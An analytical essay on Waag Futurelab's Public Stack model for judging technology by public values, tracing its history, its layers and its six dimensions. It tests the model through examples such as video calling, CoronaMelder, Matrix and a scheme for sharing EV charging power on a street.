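# The Public Stack: Waag Futurelab's model for public values in technology

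## Waag's case for technology controlled by neither companies nor states

The Public Stack is a model for judging and designing technology by public values. Waag Futurelab, a research institute in Amsterdam, launched it in 2020. The model divides a digital service into layers, from the assumptions of its owners to the position of the citizen who uses it. Waag also uses the name for any technology in which every layer rests on public values and public participation. Public values are values that a democratic society shares, such as privacy, autonomy, inclusion and accountability. They are broader than the law, since a service can obey the law and still give the people who depend on it no say in how it works.

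Engineers call the set of components that together deliver a digital service a stack. Waag's *How do we fix a broken internet?* gives the example of a WhatsApp message, which needs an application, a 4G connection and a smartphone, and cannot be sent if one of them is missing. Waag compares the stack to a *spekkoek*, a layer cake in which one bad layer spoils the whole. Waag also counts the business model, the data policy and the people who design and use the service as part of the stack. Someone who swaps WhatsApp for an open-source messenger replaces only one layer and still has the phone's operating system, along with whatever its maker does with the data.

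### From the Digital City to the Public Stack

Waag's history begins with an attempt to get ordinary people online. Stikker (2020) recalls in *open de black box* that anyone who dialled in to the internet in 1993 saw a black screen and had to type Unix commands. Marleen Stikker, now Waag's executive director, belonged to a group that devised an easier way in, called De Digitale Stad (the Digital City). It opened in 1994 and gave its residents free access. They built virtual houses, met on themed squares and argued about who should be mayor of Amsterdam. Stikker and Caroline Nevejan founded Waag in 1994 as well.

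In *Het internet is stuk* ("The internet is broken"), Stikker (2019) describes the early internet as a commons, a public good that its users maintained together, until venture capital turned it into an overheated marketplace within a few years. She attributes the loss of privacy to companies' choices rather than to the nature of the network, so other choices remain open. She admits that her own experience colours the story. In an interview with Nesta, *Internet Pioneer Marleen Stikker Q&A*, she also recalls that nobody in 1994 expected to make money from the internet. The Digital City is therefore good evidence that a public network can exist, but much weaker evidence that one can compete with companies that have capital.

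Waag was using the phrase "public stack" by 19 June 2018, two years before the launch, when it took a group of developers and campaigners out on a boat for a day-long Public Stack Summit. They discussed how to make the public stack a more viable alternative to the private one without redoing existing work, according to Waag's *Public Stack Summit*. The slides from the event, Waag's *public stack summit*, already set out the central idea in three columns. They pair the private stack with the market, closed technology and the consumer; the state stack with the state, closed technology and the subject; and the public stack with the commons, open technology and the citizen.

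Waag's later account of the origin is less exact. *Research Agenda '25* (2026) traces the model's first development to two European research projects, DECODE and ACROSS. DECODE, which built tools for citizens to control their own data, ran from February 2017 to December 2019 and helped organise the summit, which supports that half of the claim. ACROSS dealt with the exchange of data between public services in different countries. Waag dates its start to April 2021, while a project partner's announcement, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Launch of the New Horizon 2020 Project ACROSS*, gives February of that year. Both dates fall after the summit and the launch. Waag may well have refined the model in ACROSS, where it designed the governance framework, but the model cannot have originated there. Sander van der Waal, the institute's research director, says that Waag has used the model since 2019. Waag's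 *Toolkit* says the model grew into a major project during the Covid period, when the institute advised people on fair and open software for working from home.

### The argument from public space

Waag made its full case in November 2020 in the report *Digital European Public Spaces* (Van der Waal, Stikker and colleagues, 2020). The report starts with physical public spaces such as parks and squares. People are customers in a shop and employees in an office, and in both places the owner sets the rules. In a public space they act as citizens, with rights that tend to be more equal, better protected and more answerable to democratic institutions. People also need such places to argue about how they want to live together. The report then sorts physical and digital spaces into five types.

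| Type of space | Who controls it | Physical examples | Digital examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open public | The public, under commonly agreed rules; people generally have a right to be there | Parks, squares, public roads, public schools, libraries, museums | None |
| Governmental-private | Government, without open access | Prisons, military areas | Tax portals, surveillance systems |
| Personal-private | An individual | A home | A private server, a self-hosted website |
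| Communal-private | A community that shares ownership and need not admit outsiders | Churches, allotments | Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap, Decidim |
| Corporate-private | An owner who runs the space as a productive asset | Shops, warehouses | Facebook, Gmail, YouTube |

The argument depends on the empty cell, because the authors find no social contract online. By this they mean shared rules that guarantee liberties in a public space and limit what people may do there. They write that a Facebook user is a consumer bound by the company's terms, with no right to free speech on the platform. In their account, people quarrel so bitterly over bans and "fake news" labels because they expect a citizen's rights, which Facebook never offered. European law applies to such companies, but the authors see no guarantee that it will be enforced. As more of life moves online, democratic debate moves into places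 where citizens have little control over the rules.

Extending this argument from one good public website to a whole stack requires a further premise, that a space is only as public as the layers beneath it. The authors give the example of a Dutch citizen who logs in to a government service through a Google browser that tracks the visit. Stikker (2025), *Digital public spaces are essential to democracy but have eroded*, later states directly that for a space to be public, the technology embedded in it must be public too.

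The premise is demanding, since a city square stays public even if a private contractor laid the paving. It has some force because software, unlike paving, can record who uses it, and its owner can change the rules overnight. But this difference also suggests that a layer is dangerous because its owner has the power to watch or steer what happens above it. Private ownership may bring that power, and a strict enough rule might take it away.

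The three stacks differ in whose interests they serve. Companies build the private stack for profit and treat people as consumers. Governments commission the state stack to serve their populations or to monitor them, and treat people as subjects. Van der Waal and colleagues place both online tax services and mass surveillance in this stack, and note that it often overlaps with the private one. In the public stack, common values come first, the design process and the technology are open, and people are citizens with rights and obligations who can make a real choice about whether to use the technology at all.

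The authors propose that digital public spaces should be open, democratic and sustainable. "Open" means not only open access but also designing from the needs of marginalised groups instead of treating them as exceptions. "Democratic" covers transparency, accountable gatekeepers and citizens' control over their own data. "Sustainable" applies to the social and democratic life of a space as well as its environmental impact. Some preliminary rules make these values more specific: no third party may track or manipulate people, commercial ventures may operate only temporarily, and attention, which is scarce online as land is offline, should be more fairly distributed.

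### Does Wikipedia count?

Wikipedia is the obvious counterexample to the empty cell. Anyone can read it, and almost anyone can edit it without joining or paying. Van der Waal and colleagues group it with churches and allotments, as a space that is open to a specific community and guarantees nothing to the general public. This plainly doesn't describe who can use Wikipedia.

The authors have a stronger argument on accountability. A charity, the Wikimedia Foundation, hosts Wikipedia, and volunteer administrators can block editors, but the wider public elects neither. However, the authors count museums and libraries as open public spaces, though they note that each has its limits, and independent foundations run many museums. If those museums qualify, Wikipedia comes very close. Decidim, an open-source platform for citizen participation, is harder still to exclude, because when a city runs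 it for its own residents, an elected council is in charge of the rules, which is roughly what the authors ask for.

There is also a tension with Waag's own ideal of a digital commons, a set of digital resources that a community governs together. A commons need not be open without conditions, and van der Waal and colleagues describe the aim as a balance between openness and protection of the resource. The 2018 slides pair the public stack with the commons, and Wikipedia is probably the best-known digital commons. Some digital public spaces already exist if community governance is enough to make a space public, but if a public space must be accountable to all citizens, the commons falls short as well.

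"There are none" is therefore an overstatement, and the same text concedes shortly afterwards that some government portals and open forums come close. By 2025 Stikker had softened the claim to "nearly impossible to find" and acknowledged that people dispute the definition of a digital public space. Her narrow definition includes platforms that a community owns and governs, provided they host democratic deliberation, so Decidim would qualify. The more modest claim that no such space hosts most people's everyday conversation still holds, and it is enough for the rest of Waag's argument.

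### Who should own the infrastructure

The case for government-run technology is stronger than Waag's scheme suggests. Waag's own models of public space are parks, public roads and public schools, which mostly belong to governments. Taxes fund them year after year, and voters can remove the people in charge. By analogy, the digital equivalent would be a public service run by a city or a state. Waag's objection to this is surveillance, a serious concern. But the people a democratic state might watch also elect its government, and a single category covering both tax portals and secret police surveillance does little to separate good state technology from bad.

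*Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*, a policy roadmap for a public digital stack, proposes strict mechanisms to dismantle existing state surveillance and prevent new forms of it, with multilateral agreements as a check on any single government. In *The Public Interest Internet*, Robin Berjon (2024), a technologist who works on web standards, praises state-led projects such as the India Stack, a set of shared digital utilities, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund. But he warns that when one country pays for software that the whole world uses, its taxpayers subsidize everyone else, and that worldwide reliance on one country's software gives that country power over the others. He proposes that transnational bodies fund and govern technology used across borders, while states mainly serve local needs.

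Berjon also parts from Waag on ownership as such. Private operation can be fine, he holds, if the public governs the infrastructure. His worry is capture, which happens when whoever runs a system can observe or control its users' activity or extract rent from it. This seems to me the better diagnosis

 of the tracked government login, because the harm there lies in what Google can observe, and a public body with the same view of every visit would be no improvement.

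Waag has since moved some way towards a mixed answer. In its current agenda, it rejects the choice between putting government first and putting business first, and proposes that civil, private and public bodies cooperate, with ownership in the hands of the community. It draws a parallel with the energy transition, which it thinks is possible only with strong social initiatives. But the community that would own a messaging service with hundreds of millions of users is harder to identify than the community around a neighbourhood energy scheme. Waag leaves open how its preferred forms of governance could work at scale.

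Some of the people on the boat in 2018 started from the individual. Aral Balkan's live notes from the day, *Public Stack Summit*, record that his group chose individual ownership and control, together with convenience, as the core principles of a public stack. They saw protecting personhood in the digital age as a main challenge, because they believed personhood has to come before any social contract. They considered individual sovereignty necessary but not sufficient for a healthy commons. This position is attractive, partly because communities can bully their members too. Stikker reverses the dependence, arguing in her 2019 book that sovereignty can exist only within a strong democracy. Both may be right, but Balkan's priorities favour devices and servers that each person controls, which van der Waal and colleagues would class as personal and private, while Stikker's favour shared infrastructure.

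### Whether law can suffice

A law can regulate Facebook without requiring its users to learn new software or persuade their friends to move. An elected legislature also has a better claim to speak for the public than a research institute does. Van der Waal and colleagues come close to conceding the case for regulation when they complain that companies escape rights that already exist in law, since that complaint, taken alone, is an argument for enforcing those rights.

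Berjon considers regulation indispensable because he sees no other way to contain the largest companies' power, but he doubts its reach. Regulation can forbid practices but cannot explore alternatives, no state has jurisdiction over the whole internet, and in his view a single national regulator, Ireland's, undermined the European Union's data protection law. He also shows how companies can exercise control below the level at which most rules apply. In April 2024 Google's search engine had 91% of its market, and Google funded every browser with a share above 1% except Microsoft's Edge, which runs on an engine that Google dominates. Web standards are nominally voluntary, but they need browsers to adopt them. Berjon welcomed the British competition authority's intervention over Google's plans for advertising and privacy in its browser, but doubted that the authority had the mandate to reshape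 advertising infrastructure in the public interest.

Other European campaigners have reached similar conclusions. Open Future's *#Digital Public Space* calls for the EU to invest in public infrastructure after five years spent regulating large technology companies, and Commons Network's *Public-Civic Spaces Online* calls for policy that helps create other ecosystems as well as repairing market failures. These groups exist to promote public alternatives, so their agreement counts for little by itself. A better argument for public alternatives is that a legislature can prohibit a harmful service, but this does not create a useful and unprofitable one, which somebody has to build and pay for. Stikker wants both regulation of big tech and alternatives to it, so she disagrees with the regulators only about whether their work is enough.

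### Who decides which values are public

Van der Waal and colleagues write that no individual or group can dictate public values, and that finding them takes a long, open process beyond the scope of their research. As a starting point, they spoke with about fifty people, mostly from foundations, universities, media and digital-rights organisations, and drew on earlier sessions with citizens and public administrators. They then took their three values from an objective in the European Commission's digital strategy because, they write, its wording was clear, covered most of what they had heard and offered an official route into European policy. They call the list provisional, but citizens had a smaller part in choosing these values than the theory would require.

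Geert Lovink, a Dutch media theorist, would probably find this procedure too polite. In *Principles of Stacktivism*, Lovink (2020) starts from *The Stack*, design theorist Benjamin Bratton's 2016 book, which describes planetary computing as a series of layers. Lovink objects that Bratton left out society, and cites Waag's boat trip as an attempt to redesign the scheme. But he wants a political movement, "stacktivism", that would link protocol designers, hackers, local network builders and governance experts, who now work apart. His reasoning seems sound, because companies that profit from the present arrangement will not give it up just because someone has drawn a better one, and a decentralised design does not by itself decentralise power. Francesca Musiani, a researcher whom Lovink quotes, warns that engineers too readily assume it does.

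Lovink is much weaker on legitimacy. He calls stacktivism a sovereign attitude that could be considered "post-democratic", and says its adherents need nobody's permission. A small group that rewrites the internet's protocols on its own authority has the same defect that Waag finds in technology companies, even if movements may begin that way. Waag's method is slower, but it at least lets other people take part.

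PublicSpaces is a Dutch coalition that helps public organisations find alternatives to commercial platforms. Its representative explains in Civitates' *Reimagining the internet as a public space* that the coalition works out with each organisation which public values matter most to it, because organisations differ too much for uniform advice. This approach is workable and does not require continent-wide agreement. But it lets each organisation rank the values for itself, and a broadcaster's managers may rank them differently than its users would.

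## How the model works, from four layers to six dimensions

Waag set out the first version of the model in April 2020 in *Routekaart Digitale Toekomst*, a roadmap for the digitalisation committee of the Dutch House of Representatives. The model depicts technology as an iceberg. The tip is the part citizens see in daily life. The technical layers are under water, followed by the design process that produced them and, at the bottom, the foundation. Waag argues that because people made the whole iceberg, they can also redesign it.

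Two imaginary towns can illustrate the layers. Each wants an app for borrowing e-books from the public library, and the apps they choose lend the same books. One town accepts a free app from a company that sells advertising in it. In the other, library members pay for the app through their subscription.

### The four layers

The foundation contains the decisions that precede any design work, including those nobody made consciously. Waag divides it into four parts. The first, assumptions, covers what problem an initiative should solve, whom it affects and who defines success. The advertising company would define success as time spent in the app, because it can sell that time, while the members' library would probably count loans. Rights and values covers how the initiative protects human rights and whether anyone represents future generations. Governance covers who is accountable for the initiative,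 and to whom. The social and economic part covers where the money comes from, how risk and profit are divided, whether the production chain is fair and how the initiative burdens the environment. The roadmap attaches nearly forty questions to these four parts and no such list to the layers above them, so a critique that uses the model mostly examines the foundation.

The design process turns those answers into practical choices about who helps think up the service, who tests it and whose interests it serves. The company might test its app on advertisers and frequent readers, while the members' library has more reason to include people who read with difficulty.

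The technology layer consists of five layers: infrastructure such as cables and data centres, devices, firmware and drivers, operating systems, and applications. Four "context layers" run across all five: the service as a whole, security, protocols and standards, and data and algorithms. Van der Waal and colleagues illustrate this with a song on Spotify. The app reaches the headphones through the operating system and the firmware, and the song usually comes from a data centre over the internet. Each layer has its own designers, builders and forms of organisation, so Waag concludes that each also offers different opportunities for oversight. With protocols, for example, anyone can email anyone else because email uses an open standard, whereas a closed protocol like WhatsApp's ties both people to one company's service. In the advertising app, the technology layer would contain software that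 records what each reader opens. The members' app needs only to check that a reader has a valid membership.

The citizen perspective, at the top, covers how people deal with the technology and how far they took part in its design. A long consultation doesn't guarantee a good app, and makers who consult nobody can still produce one that is private and pleasant. Waag wants both the design process and the result to be good. A reader who borrows a book about debt from the advertising app may start to see offers of credit. The members' app avoids this, but a neighbour who cannot afford the subscription gets no e-books.

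Van der Waal and colleagues argue that problems begin at the foundation and affect every layer above it, so fixing individual faults will not work. The library example partly supports this argument. If the town forced the company to remove its tracking software, the company would still need income and would look for it elsewhere in the app. But technology also constrains the foundation. The members' app runs on phones whose operating systems come from Apple or Google, and the library cannot change that. The Dutch government faced the same limit with CoronaMelder, its Covid warning app.

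A public stack has to meet Waag's standard in every layer, so the members' app would fail along with the advertising app, even though most people would say the members' app is much better.

### Inside the design process

After Waag published the model, designers asked how they could put its principles into practice. Waag responded with *Technologie ontwerpen vanuit publieke waarden* (2022) ("Designing technology from public values"), a study with the digital agency INFO and the Cities of Things Lab at TU Delft. The project was small, with a budget of €45,648 according to the *Public Stack* page of CLICKNL, the Dutch innovation body for the creative industry. The researchers did desk research, interviewed designers and developers of three types of digital service, and held one expert session. Waag reports elsewhere that service designers then tried the methods on current INFO projects, but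 the study contains no results from those trials, so its advice is best read as informed suggestions from practitioners.

The study's most useful move is to widen what counts as design. It distinguishes five parts, which need not follow one another in time:

- **The reason for building.** Who noticed the problem, and how do they know that anyone needs this product?
- **The business model.** Who pays, and how will the service stay solvent? Waag thinks the values in this part largely determine the rest of the process.
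- **The organisation.** Who has a say inside it, and how open is it to outsiders? Design teams sometimes skip this part.
- **The technical choices.** These include the interface, which can steer people's behaviour, and outside suppliers of payments, storage or hosting, whose own practices affect the privacy of everyone who uses the product.
- **Maintenance.** Who keeps the service secure and accessible after its launch, and what do they continue to optimise it for?

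On this view, a financial adviser who picks an app's revenue model is designing the app as much as the person who draws its buttons. A public library that signs an advertising contract before hiring an ethical interface designer has hired her too late, because the contract is already part of the design.

Waag then asks two questions about every part. The first is which assumptions are unspoken. Designers should state who they are optimising for, why they expect the service to solve the problem and why they need personal data. This reveals little if the members of a small team all share the same assumptions, so the second question is who is missing from the discussion. That includes people whom the service affects only indirectly, such as library staff who will have to help confused readers. Sometimes they should take part themselves, but in other cases a representative is enough.

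Several interview respondents said they had more freedom to question a client's assumptions when working for a small or new company than when working for a government. If their experience is typical, the institutions with the strongest duty to public values buy technology in a way that makes those values hard to discuss. Public tenders come with formal lists of requirements, and a designer can do little to change them after winning the contract. Waag therefore advises designers to start the conversation before the client writes the list, and clients to put values into the tender.

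Waag describes three ways to bring in the interests of people outside the team. Designers can investigate the effects themselves, through an impact assessment beforehand and monitoring afterwards. This takes the least effort but is the weakest way, because it leaves the decision with the people who already had it. Waag cites the Facebook Files, the *Wall Street Journal*'s series on internal company documents, as a case in which a company knew of harmful effects and often failed to act. Designers can also open the process, so that those affected contribute ideas or share in decisions. That gives people real influence, but it takes time, which may be scarce for those with the most to lose. The third way is to publish the team's choices and dilemmas, for instance in an "ethical leaflet" like the one in a box of medicine, so that outsiders can object. Publication only helps if somebody reads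 the leaflet and has the power to respond. Waag also worries about companies that advertise choices that look important but barely change the design.

### Citizens instead of users

In Waag's short history of software design, designers first asked whether a program worked, then whether people could understand it, and later what using it was like. With Value Sensitive Design, they also asked what a product does to the people and the world around its user. Batya Friedman described the method in a series of papers, and Waag summarises it as three investigations. In the conceptual one, designers list the people with a stake in a technology and their values. In the empirical one, they study how those values interact with people's behaviour and psychology. In the technical one, they examine which features support or obstruct the values. For a library app, designers might list readers, parents,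 authors and librarians, find out whether people borrow different books when they know someone keeps a record, and look for a way to check membership without storing names.

Waag says that its process differs because it puts public values and human rights at the centre and takes the citizen, not the user, as its reference point. The contrast with Value Sensitive Design is less sharp than this suggests, since by Waag's description that method already considers people who never use the product and includes universal values that no participant has to propose. Waag adds that the values get their authority from constitutional democracy, which guarantees citizens certain rights that a designer may not trade away merely because users seem content. Readers using the advertising app might happily accept adverts in return for free books, and a designer who cares only about users could stop there, but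 one who considers citizens would still have to ask whether a public library should let anyone record what people read.

The word "citizen" is also a problem because it excludes residents without citizenship, who borrow books too. Waag now often refers to both residents and citizens. It also treats Value Sensitive Design as a complement to its own approach, and its current agenda lists the method as one of four pillars of its research, alongside art-science, citizen science and critical making.

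### The six dimensions

In its research agenda for 2025–2028, Waag reorganised the model into six dimensions, each with questions for assessing an existing technology or designing a new one. When Waag announced the agenda, Sander van der Waal linked the new version to digital autonomy, which he considers more important than ever. Waag does not map the dimensions onto the old layers, but each can be traced back to them.

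| Dimension | What Waag asks | Nearest place in the 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Power and representation | Who sits at the design table, and who decides which skills matter? Do nature and future generations have a voice? | Design process, citizen perspective and parts of the foundation |
| Assumptions | What worldview do the people at the table have, and how does it show in the design? | Foundation: assumptions |
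| Ownership | How can ownership serve the common good? | A brief mention under assumptions |
| Governance | Which structures put the public interest first, and how can they work at scale? | Foundation: governance |
| Legislation and regulation | How can new laws contribute to a just society? | Foundation: rights and values |
| Ecology | How can technology stay within the limits of the planet? | Foundation: social and economic considerations |

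The foundation has grown to make up almost the whole model, and ownership has expanded the most. The 2020 roadmap mentioned ownership in a sentence and included a question about whose initiative a project was. Waag now supports its case for community ownership with the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's idea of a "plural sector", made up of organisations that belong neither to the state nor to private investors. It also points to open-source licences and to steward-ownership, a legal form that keeps control of a company with people committed to its purpose. A town could use this dimension to ask whether a group of libraries should own the e-book app together.

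The role of law has also changed since 2020, when it was mainly a standard that technology had to meet. Waag now also treats the legal system as part of the problem, following Reijer Passchier, a researcher on technology and the rule of law, who has shown how that system helped large technology companies rise. Designers must therefore respect the law while distrusting it. These two attitudes are consistent if fundamental rights are the baseline and other rules need reform, though Waag does not say exactly which rules.

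Ecology took the longest to become a dimension of the model. Waag's slides from 2018 listed "natural/human resources" as one item in the stack. In 2020 the foundation included a handful of questions about the environment and a reference to Kate Raworth's "doughnut" model of an economy that meets human needs within planetary limits. Waag's *Towards regenerative technologies* (2025) then argued that the model should give ecology more prominence, because all computing depends on natural resources and "there simply is no 100% green tech". The resulting dimension covers water, energy, land, raw materials and emissions, costs that companies and states leave out of their annual figures.

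The technical layers became less prominent, and none of the six dimensions is about operating systems, firmware, protocols or data as such. Waag continues to work on these subjects, and its research programmes include work on smartphone software and decentralised networks. *More grip on technology with the Public Stack Academy*, which describes Waag's training course for professionals, still presents the model as a way to dissect the layers of digital technology. The broader dimensions also suit the agenda's range, which runs from social media to satellites and quantum technology. But a librarian would need the 2020 list to find out that the phone's operating system gives each reader an advertising identifier, because she could answer all six sets of questions about the e-book app without learning this.

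The model also no longer has a fixed place for the question of who pays. In 2020 Waag asked directly about the financing model and how society shares risk and profit. The agenda covers money under ownership, under assumptions and in its introductory pages on the economy. This seems a mistake, because the two library apps differ only in their source of income, and Waag itself found in 2022 that the source of income shapes most of what follows.

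### Resilience and the Material Stack

The agenda names four forms of resilience as the model's criteria. Waag defines resilience as a society's capacity to withstand shocks and to respond, learn and adapt. Economic resilience means regenerating resources, and growth or profit is a poor measure of it. Social resilience means that people can rely on constitutional institutions and social security, have a say in decisions that affect them and settle conflicts peacefully. Planetary resilience puts the ecological system at the centre and includes the rights of nature. Technological resilience requires Europe to control its own software, data, AI and digital infrastructure.

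These are goals more than criteria, because Waag sets no threshold for any of them and does not say which dimension to judge by which form of resilience. The goals can also conflict. New European data centres would strengthen Europe's control over its infrastructure, but they would use more land, water and energy. VU Amsterdam's *Towards digital autonomy* describes a January 2026 event, organised by Waag and a university, where speakers were more optimistic. Patricia Lago, a professor of software engineering at VU Amsterdam, said that sustainability is impossible without digital autonomy. Robert Keus, who runs the AI company GreenPT, argued that only control over the full stack makes environmental impact transparent. He sells such a service, but his reasoning is plausible, since a customer cannot measure the energy use of machines that a supplier keeps hidden. The conflict remains, however,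 because measuring environmental impact does not reduce it.

Waag is also developing a Material Stack, a new layer at the base of the model. It will cover the origin of raw materials and semi-finished products, energy sources and working conditions. Waag is also experimenting with new materials in its own workshops for digital fabrication, textiles and biology. Much of the new layer overlaps with the ecology dimension, and its clearest addition is labour. The 2020 roadmap included the question of whether the production chain was fair, but none of the six dimensions does, so without the Material Stack the miners and factory workers behind a phone would have no obvious place in the model. Waag now combines dimensions with at least one layer, and it has yet to explain how the two fit together.

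### Questions without a ranking

Neither version contains scores, weights or a rule for choosing between public values that conflict. Suppose parents want to see which books their children borrow through the library app, and their fifteen-year-old daughter wants to read about sexuality without them knowing. The parents can appeal to safety and the daughter to privacy. Waag's method would usefully include both sides in the discussion and make their values explicit, but it would not determine what the library should build. Waag discusses the clash between safety and privacy in the 2022 study and concludes that designers must weigh it separately for each service.

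The study does suggest that moments of friction reveal which values prevail. For example, Amazon dropped an AI recruitment tool after failing to remove its bias in favour of men, and Waag concludes that Amazon valued diversity above efficiency in this case. Perhaps it did, but a company might also drop such a tool because it fears lawsuits, or because a tool that overlooks good candidates isn't efficient. The outcome of a conflict is weak evidence of anyone's values, and even less useful for deciding how the next conflict should end.

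Waag replies that public values need collective and continuous care, and that no checklist can capture them. Without that care, narrower values such as efficiency soon take over. A digital service is also never finished, because every update reopens earlier choices. A socially engaged attitude therefore matters more than any particular method. Waag acknowledges that, as far as it knows, few or no services fully meet its principles.

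Much of the reply is right. Organisations do learn to tick boxes, and a single fixed score for privacy would mean little for both a library app and a hospital system. But the reply only addresses a demand for a checklist. A method can leave the weighing to people and still specify who decides when they disagree, what reasons they must give and how someone can appeal. Waag's advice to record and publish choices helps, but it doesn't specify who has the last word, which in practice will usually be whoever pays for the design. This gap matters more now that Waag presents the model as an assessment framework. A town choosing between two imperfect apps needs to know which failing is worse, but Waag's layer cake analogy treats both apps as spoiled and gives no way to rank them.

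Waag does set some basic requirements. The 2022 study treats compliance with the law as a minimum, and Waag now calls human rights non-negotiable and says that data minimisation (collecting no more data than a service needs) should always be a starting point. These requirements are enough to reject the advertising app's tracking, however cheap the books are. They don't settle the quarrel between the parents and their daughter, because both sides can appeal to a right.

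Others can add their own criteria to the model. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, has adapted the four layers into a proposed "Democracy Stack" for digital public infrastructure. It suggests that such systems should advance four key indicators of democracy. An assessor would then know what to measure, but not how much of one indicator to give up for another.

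## Can such technology be built and adopted?

Waag faced this kind of trade-off with video calling in 2020, when lockdowns made people depend on it. For their report that year, van der Waal and colleagues tried several calling tools and installed a public server for one of them, the open-source Jitsi. They then used the model to examine how such calls work.

### Privacy and convenience in a video call

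In the simplest kind of video call, known as peer-to-peer, the callers' devices connect directly and no third party handles the conversation. In a call among six people, each device sends its sound and picture to five others and receives five streams, so thirty streams cross the network. For N people the total is N × (N − 1), so a call among twelve needs 132. A cheap phone on a slow connection soon cannot keep up as the call grows. A server can reduce the load, because each device sends its stream only once and the server passes it on, but whoever runs the server may be able to watch the call.

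Callers can rarely do without a server. Many networks hide the addresses of their devices for security, and two hidden devices usually need outside help to reach each other. Even Signal, a messaging app built for privacy, uses servers to set up calls and sometimes to carry them. A direct connection can also be less private. It would reveal the user's internet address to a stranger, so Signal routes a call through its servers when the other person is not in the user's address book.

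Transport encryption stops outsiders from reading a call's data on its way to the server, but the server can still read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the callers can. The server then cannot record the meeting, let someone dial in by ordinary phone or save bandwidth by detecting who is speaking. End-to-end encryption also gives each device more to do, which is hardest on people with old equipment. Waag wants designers to start from the needs of marginalised groups, but the most private design may exclude some of them.

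In November 2020, van der Waal and colleagues listed WhatsApp, WebEx, Signal and Jami as services with end-to-end encryption. Jitsi and two other well-known open-source tools did not have it yet. This was awkward for Waag, because WhatsApp, a product of the private stack, protected the content of a call better than the open-source tool on Waag's own server. The list is too old to show what the tools offer today.

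The authors argue that a powerful server need not threaten privacy if its users control it, as when an organisation runs one for its own staff. This suits an organisation with capable administrators, but the authors warn that a well-meaning host may lack the resources to keep hackers out. They also report that blind people had trouble with Jitsi, which relies on visual cues that screen readers cannot read. They recommend no single tool and leave whoever is choosing one to weigh the options.

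### Proving something without giving a name

A public forum has to cope with fake accounts, but requiring real names would silence people with good reasons to hide theirs, such as journalists under repressive governments. Van der Waal and colleagues propose verifiable credentials. An authority signs a statement about a person, who can then show that statement and nothing else. For example, someone answering a city's questionnaire could prove that she lives there without revealing who she is. Van der Waal and colleagues considered the existing app IRMA a mature version of this technique.

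They illustrate it with an imaginary health forum about a single disease. Anyone may join without giving a name. Participants can carry a label that marks them as a medical professional, a patient or a relative. The health board vouches for the doctors, a hospital or specialist for the patients, and the patients for their relatives. If someone without a label raves about a new medicine, the others may suspect a sales pitch.

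The labels would help, but they verify a speaker's role, not her motives. A doctor paid by the manufacturer would have the same label as any other doctor. On a forum about a rare disease, two or three truthful labels might also be enough to identify someone.

Reputation is a greater concern in the paper. If ratings could move between platforms, a careful Airbnb guest would find it easier to borrow a stranger's car, but a high score could become a condition for taking part in society. The paper distinguishes its idea from China's social credit system, in which the state makes the claims about people, but concedes that the social effects could be just as undesirable. The forum is a thought experiment, so it shows that the idea is coherent but not whether patients would go to the trouble of collecting labels.

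### Two services that came close

Waag's 2022 design study contains two real examples. The first is CoronaMelder, which the Dutch health ministry commissioned so that people with Covid-19 could warn others through their phones. The minister initially asked companies for proposals, which caused an outcry because a single company might have been able to use the government's authority to track citizens. A coalition of 45 organisations and experts, including Waag, demanded an app that was transparent, voluntary, fully anonymous and easy to use, served no commercial purpose and was overseen by independent experts.

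The ministry changed its approach. Its team published the code, designs and underlying research from the start, and discussed them in the open chat group of Code for NL, a community of developers that had criticised the first plan. The team tested the app with people who were over sixty, had difficulty reading, had a visual impairment or spoke little Dutch. It interviewed more than 180 citizens, and over 750 citizens and experts gave feedback on the designs. Waag takes these figures from an account on the website of Valsplat, a user-research agency.

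However, the ministry had chosen an architecture by Google and Apple before any of these people had a say. They could influence the app but not the layer beneath it, which the coalition strongly criticised. Waag nevertheless calls the process groundbreaking. Waag is hardly neutral, because it belonged to the coalition whose demands the ministry partly met, though it does report the failure over Google and Apple. It also judges only how the ministry made the app, not whether the app slowed the virus.

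Waag is now working on the missing layer through Mobifree, a project to develop ethical smartphone software that depends less on companies outside Europe. Waag's *Research Agenda '25–'28* describes this aim but gives no user numbers. If Mobifree succeeds, a future government might have an alternative. But a warning app has to run on the phones people already own, so an alternative that few people use would not have helped the ministry in 2020.

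The second example is Matrix, an open standard for chat. Its founders, Matthew Hodgson and Amandine Le Pape, set out in 2014 to give chat an open standard like email's. Matrix copies each message to the servers of everyone in the conversation, encrypts it end to end and can connect to other networks such as Slack and Teams. The best-known Matrix app is Element, made by a company of the same name.

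Waag is mainly interested in how the founders separated ownership from income. In February 2022 a non-profit foundation owned the standard, and Element's staff held two of its five seats. Element avoided advertising and selling data. It earned money by building features for sponsors, running servers and advising clients such as ministries with strict security requirements. The French government, for example, paid for voice messages, which then became available to everyone.

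This arrangement makes it hard for the company to close the standard, but the company still understands it better than anyone else. Waag acknowledges that other parties may come to depend on that expertise. Sponsorship also lets governments and large clients decide what gets built first. Waag also wonders whether Matrix simply adds another protocol without changing much for most people. Some critics doubted from the beginning that Matrix was needed, because an older open standard, XMPP, already existed.

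Waag offered these two services as examples of good practice, not as complete public stacks. It conceded in the same study that few or no services fully met its principles, so the claim that a complete public stack can exist still rested on argument.

### Sharing a street's electricity

The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, a government body, asked Waag to work out what a public stack for charging electric cars might look like. Waag's *Een Public Stack voor laadinfrastructuur* (2021) ("A Public Stack for charging infrastructure") draws on desk research, interviews and consultations with experts from municipalities, companies, grid operators and research institutes. "Smart" chargers use data and algorithms to decide when each car gets power, and few people know how this works. As electricity becomes scarcer at busy times and prices vary more, Waag fears that drivers with more money will crowd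 out the rest.

It therefore proposes a basic right to a minimum charging speed. Above the minimum, "public defaults" would set each car's share, based on the neighbourhood's usual needs, the local storage capacity and the driver's own preferences. Suppose a street can supply 20 kilowatts to its chargers and five cars plug in after work. A guaranteed minimum of 3 kilowatts per car takes up 15, and the defaults distribute the other 5. No driver can pay to push a neighbour below 3 kilowatts. If two more cars arrive, the guarantees add up to 21 kilowatts, which is more than the street can supply. Someone must then make a political decision to lower the minimum, strengthen the grid or limit the number of chargers.

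This is one of Waag's most useful applications of the model, because it turns a value into a rule that an engineer could implement and a citizen could dispute. Waag borrows three scenarios from a Dutch planning agency, in which companies, the state or groups of citizens run the electricity system, and finds the citizens' version closest to the public stack. But it recognises that communities can also be unfair, and says the best-organised energy cooperative should not be the only one to benefit.

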